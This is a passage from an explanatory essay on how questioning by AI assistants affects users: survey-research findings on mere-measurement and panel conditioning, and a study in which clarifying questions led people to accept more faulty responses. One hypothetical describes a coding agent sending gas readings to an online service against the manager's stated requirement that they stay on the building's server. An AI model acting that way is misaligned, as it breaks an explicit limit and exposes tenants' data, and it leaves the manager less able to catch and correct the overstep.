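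A question can even favor an option it doesn't mention. In *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, Morwitz and Fitzsimons asked some students how likely they were to try a Canadian candy bar, then let them choose one of five brands. These students were more likely than students who weren't asked to choose a brand they already liked, and less likely to choose one they disliked. Similarly, an agent that asks "How important is it to see trends over time?" might nudge a manager who likes charts towards a chart.

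Later reviews suggest these effects are much smaller than the early experiments implied. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of people would have done something anyway, an effect of that size raises the share to about 60%. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviors, and among students. The review found little support for any of the main explanations, including the idea that questions bring existing opinions to mind, though it could test them only indirectly.

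Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, reviewed only randomized trials on health. Across 43 trials with more than 104,000 people, the average effect of being asked was 0.06, enough to raise a 50% rate to between 52% and 53%. The average was −0.02, essentially zero, in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37. Registration makes it harder to publish only favorable results. They also found statistical signs that unfavorable results were missing.

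Miles and colleagues still think the effect is real, partly because it remained (at 0.07) in the trials with the fewest methodological flaws. The registered trials had inconsistent results and covered different behaviors, so they don't rule out the effect. But they include more than half of all participants, so they are hard to dismiss.

A newer review is more positive. Long, Huberts and colleagues (2025), in *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes*, found that patients who answered questionnaires were 17% more likely to show the outcome under study, usually attending a check-up or getting treatment. However, this figure includes only studies that mentioned the effect by name, which may have favored studies that found it.

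Saying they will check the readings every week therefore probably makes a manager only slightly more likely to do so, if at all. A shift of two or three percentage points would matter more to a company whose assistant asks millions of shoppers about their plans.

### Repeated interviews and long forms

An assistant that remembers its users and questions them every week resembles a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly. Survey researchers call it panel conditioning when earlier interviews change what panel members do or how they answer.

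It is hard to measure, because people who agree to repeated interviews differ from people who don't. Bach and Eckman (2019), in *Participating in a panel survey changes respondents' labour market behaviour*, got around this with official records on German households that received unemployment benefits. They compared a random sample that the survey had selected with another random sample that it had not. Only 22.8% of people in the first sample belonged to a household that took part, so a simple comparison of the two samples would understate the effect. In its simplest form, the correction is:

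effect of taking part = (outcome in selected sample − outcome in other sample) / share of selected sample that took part

Bach and Eckman found that taking part in a yearly survey about job-training and similar programs led people to use these programs more. The data came from official records, so the increase can't be just a change in what people reported. To take an invented figure, if program use were one point higher in the selected sample, the effect on participants would be about 4.4 points, assuming that being selected changes nothing for people who never take part.

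The direction of such effects is hard to predict. Bach and Eckman cite a Dutch study in which an interview about saving for retirement led people to save less. In *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (2011), Zwane, Zinman and colleagues found that surveys increased use of water treatment products and medical insurance but had no effect on borrowing. They suggest that surveys sometimes draw attention to things people had been overlooking.

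Panel conditioning seems to have less effect on opinions. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* reports little evidence of it in Pew's own national panel, including in an experiment that gave some members extra surveys. *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions* (Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel, 2013) found that new respondents said "don't know" more often than experienced ones to hard questions about preferences, but the preferences that the two groups stated did not differ systematically. An assistant shouldn't assume that a regular user who has stopped choosing "I'd need to see it" now knows what they want, because they may just have become used to choosing one of the other options.

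Survey researchers treat panel conditioning as an error, because a panel that has changed no longer represents the population. For an assistant with one user, the change can be a benefit, as when its questions make the manager realize they need backups. But as with example drafts, the assistant shouldn't treat a wish it prompted as something the manager wanted all along.

People also drop out when they are questioned repeatedly. In the German panel, 6,691 households gave at least one interview in the first year and 3,391 in the second. People can abandon a single form too. If a share *q* of users gives up at each question, (1 − *q*)ⁿ of them finish *n* questions. If *q* were 3%, an invented figure, 89% would finish a form with four questions, about the length of ChatGPT's shopping forms, and 74% would finish one with ten. A developer should record where people leave, because the loss probably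 varies by question and completed forms alone overrepresent patient users.

Unlike survey respondents, who lose almost nothing by quitting, users who quit may not get the report they came for. Some will therefore tap through the remaining questions without much thought, which looks like success if the developer counts only completed forms.

### Two questions before a response

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how clarifying questions affect what people do with an assistant's response. They asked 180 people, most of whom used AI at least once a week, to each make three everyday decisions with an assistant. Half received the assistant's response immediately, while the other half answered two clarifying questions first.

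Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. In one task, participants had to choose a smart lock and arrange its installation. The lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose whether to fit it themselves or pay someone else. The assistant asked about participants' preferences in two of the three parts and described a benefit and a drawback of each option.

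The researchers assembled the responses, each about 200 words long, from paragraphs they had prepared. Each participant saw one response that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For people who answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other was in the part it hadn't. Every response followed these participants' stated preferences. Someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so that included a mounting bracket that would take two weeks to arrive.

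The requirements stayed on the screen beside the response, so participants could find the fault by comparing the two. They then either used the response unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted to change and wrote a request to the assistant.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
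| Time deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, all responses | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, correct responses | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty responses | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Later said they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | No |

People who answered questions also reported more satisfaction with the assistant (5.3 compared with 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and less need to double-check its plans (5.1 compared with 5.7). Few of them thought answering took much extra effort.

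People's behavior depended heavily on where the fault was. When the fault was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about, they behaved almost exactly like people who had received no questions.

| Measure | No questions | Fault in a part not asked about | Fault in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole response | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
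| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 37% | 23% |

Suppose the manager has told the coding agent that the gas readings must stay on the building's own server. The agent asks whether the weekly summary should be a chart or a table, and the manager chooses a chart. The agent then makes it by sending the readings to an online service. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the manager is less likely to object because the agent asked about the format and delivered the one the manager chose.

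### The sense of being understood

Zheng and colleagues explain this through grounding, a concept from a 1991 paper by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. Grounding is the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to continue. A question, an answer and an acknowledgment give both speakers evidence of that understanding. When someone says they want to fit the lock themselves and the assistant plans for that, the exchange establishes only what the person prefers. Installation may then feel settled, even though the exchange did not establish that the bracket would arrive on time.

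Some of the participants' ratings fit this account. Those who answered questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences better (5.4 compared with 4.9) and that they had less to keep track of. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so those who answered questions may have come to see this task as settled without thinking more highly of the assistant.

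Yet when Zheng and colleagues asked these same people directly, 81% agreed that the questions had made them trust the response more. Acquiescence could explain some of that agreement. Comparing the two groups is a better test than asking people how a question affected them.

Personalization is a competing explanation. When the assistant had asked about a part, the paragraph on that part always followed the participant's choice. Readers may scrutinize a paragraph less when it obviously suits them, whether or not a conversation came before it. Participants may also have needed less time to read about options they had already considered while answering.

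Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate grounding from personalization, and they suspect both play a part. An experiment could separate them by collecting all participants' preferences a week earlier and personalizing every response, but asking only half of them questions just before they read their response. If that half still checked less than the other half, personalization couldn't be the whole explanation.

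### How much of the extra acceptance is a mistake?

People who answered questions had good reason to accept more responses, because those responses suited them better. Without questions, the researchers chose one of two preferences at random for each of the three parts, so all three matched what the person wanted only one time in eight. With questions, two parts always matched and the third matched half the time, so all three matched in half the responses. Requests based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11% of responses, which could account for much of the 14-point drop in requests overall.

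This better match could explain all of the extra acceptance of correct responses and some of the extra acceptance of faulty ones. A person who is asked no questions may reject a plan because they dislike the hotel, without noticing that lunch is at the wrong time. If they are asked about the hotel first, they no longer have that reason to object, so they may accept the plan with the lunch error even though they read it just as carefully.

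The measures that directly concern faults provide weaker evidence of carelessness. People who answered questions named the fault less often and were less likely to say they had noticed it, but either difference could be due to chance. They were about as good as the other group at telling correct responses from faulty ones. Their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for correct responses than for faulty ones, compared with 22 points in the other group. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any response, rather than worse at judging between them.

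The shorter review times are ambiguous too. Zheng and colleagues started timing when the response arrived, so they didn't count the time people spent thinking about the decision while answering. Some of the 26 seconds may have moved to before the response.

The comparison between the two kinds of fault is the strongest evidence of a problem, because the same people named fewer faults in the parts the assistant had asked about (23%) than in the other parts (37%). Even here, a mismatched preference may have given some people a reason to write a request, and so a chance to mention the fault too. When the researchers later explained each fault, the share who said they had noticed it was only slightly lower for the parts asked about (37% compared with 43%), a difference that could be chance. But memory is unreliable at that point, since people who said they had only suspected a problem had accepted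 the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, about as often as people who said they had noticed nothing.

The experiment could have made people either more or less careful than real users. Participants sent requests the researchers had written, about requirements that weren't their own, and had no lock to install afterwards. A manager who wrote the request would probably remember their own deadline better. On the other hand, the researchers told participants to check the response against the requirements and kept those requirements in view, which few assistants do.

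The faults were also easier to find than many real ones. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error, so Zheng and colleagues left factual errors out of the main experiment.

Whether the questions do more good than harm depends on how often responses are faulty. In the experiment, two in three were. Suppose an assistant makes such a mistake in only one response in ten, and people accept correct and faulty responses at the same rates as in the experiment. If the assistant asked questions, people would accept about 13 or 14 more correct responses and one more faulty one for every 100 responses. That is worthwhile if the fault means a late lock, but not if it exposes tenants' data. People may also check less when faults are rare, which could change these rates.

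### Helping users check the result

Zheng and colleagues propose several remedies but tested none of them. One is for the assistant to show which parts of a response it personalized, which requirements it checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They warn against marking a whole topic as "covered", because this could strengthen the impression that it needs no more attention.

An assistant could also list what it didn't ask about, which would be honest but may direct users' attention to the wrong place. In the experiment, people checked those parts about as well as if they had received no questions, and the extra faults got through in the parts the assistant had asked about. For the parts it asked about, it would probably help more to show each requirement beside the fact that should satisfy it, such as "Needed within one week; bracket arrives in two weeks." If the user saw only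 a tick next to "Installation deadline", they would have to trust the same model that made the mistake.

The assistant can also check its own work more thoroughly wherever it has used the user's answers. It can identify these places from the questions it asked, and the checks require no effort from the user. Zheng and colleagues intend such checks to supplement the user's own, since a model that has misinterpreted a requirement may well do so again.

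A third possibility is to ask the user to compare the result with their requirements before accepting it. Studies in other settings give this some support. Zheng and colleagues cite research showing that people relied less on bad AI advice when they were made to think before accepting it, although they liked the experience less. In another study, questions that prompted people to reason about an AI's claims helped them recognize which were flawed. Nobody in these studies had just answered clarifying questions, so this check may work differently for someone who already feels understood.

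Links to sources would not have exposed the faults in this experiment, because every paragraph reported its sources accurately. For example, the bracket did take two weeks to arrive. Participants also opened sources for fewer than half the responses.

The agent could instead restate the requirement in the question: "The readings have to stay on your server. Should I make a chart there, or a table?" This reminds the manager of the requirement just before they see the result, and lets them correct the agent if it has misunderstood. Restating the requirement would make the question longer, and no experiment has yet shown that it helps people catch more faults.

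A developer who tries any of these remedies needs to measure more than satisfaction and follow-up requests. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, questions raised satisfaction and reduced requests for changes, which would normally count as success, but people also accepted more faulty responses. To test a remedy, the developer could repeat the experiment with planted faults and count how many of the faults people catch. For real tasks, where planting faults would be wrong, the developer could compare how often users who were and weren't asked questions later undo something they had accepted.
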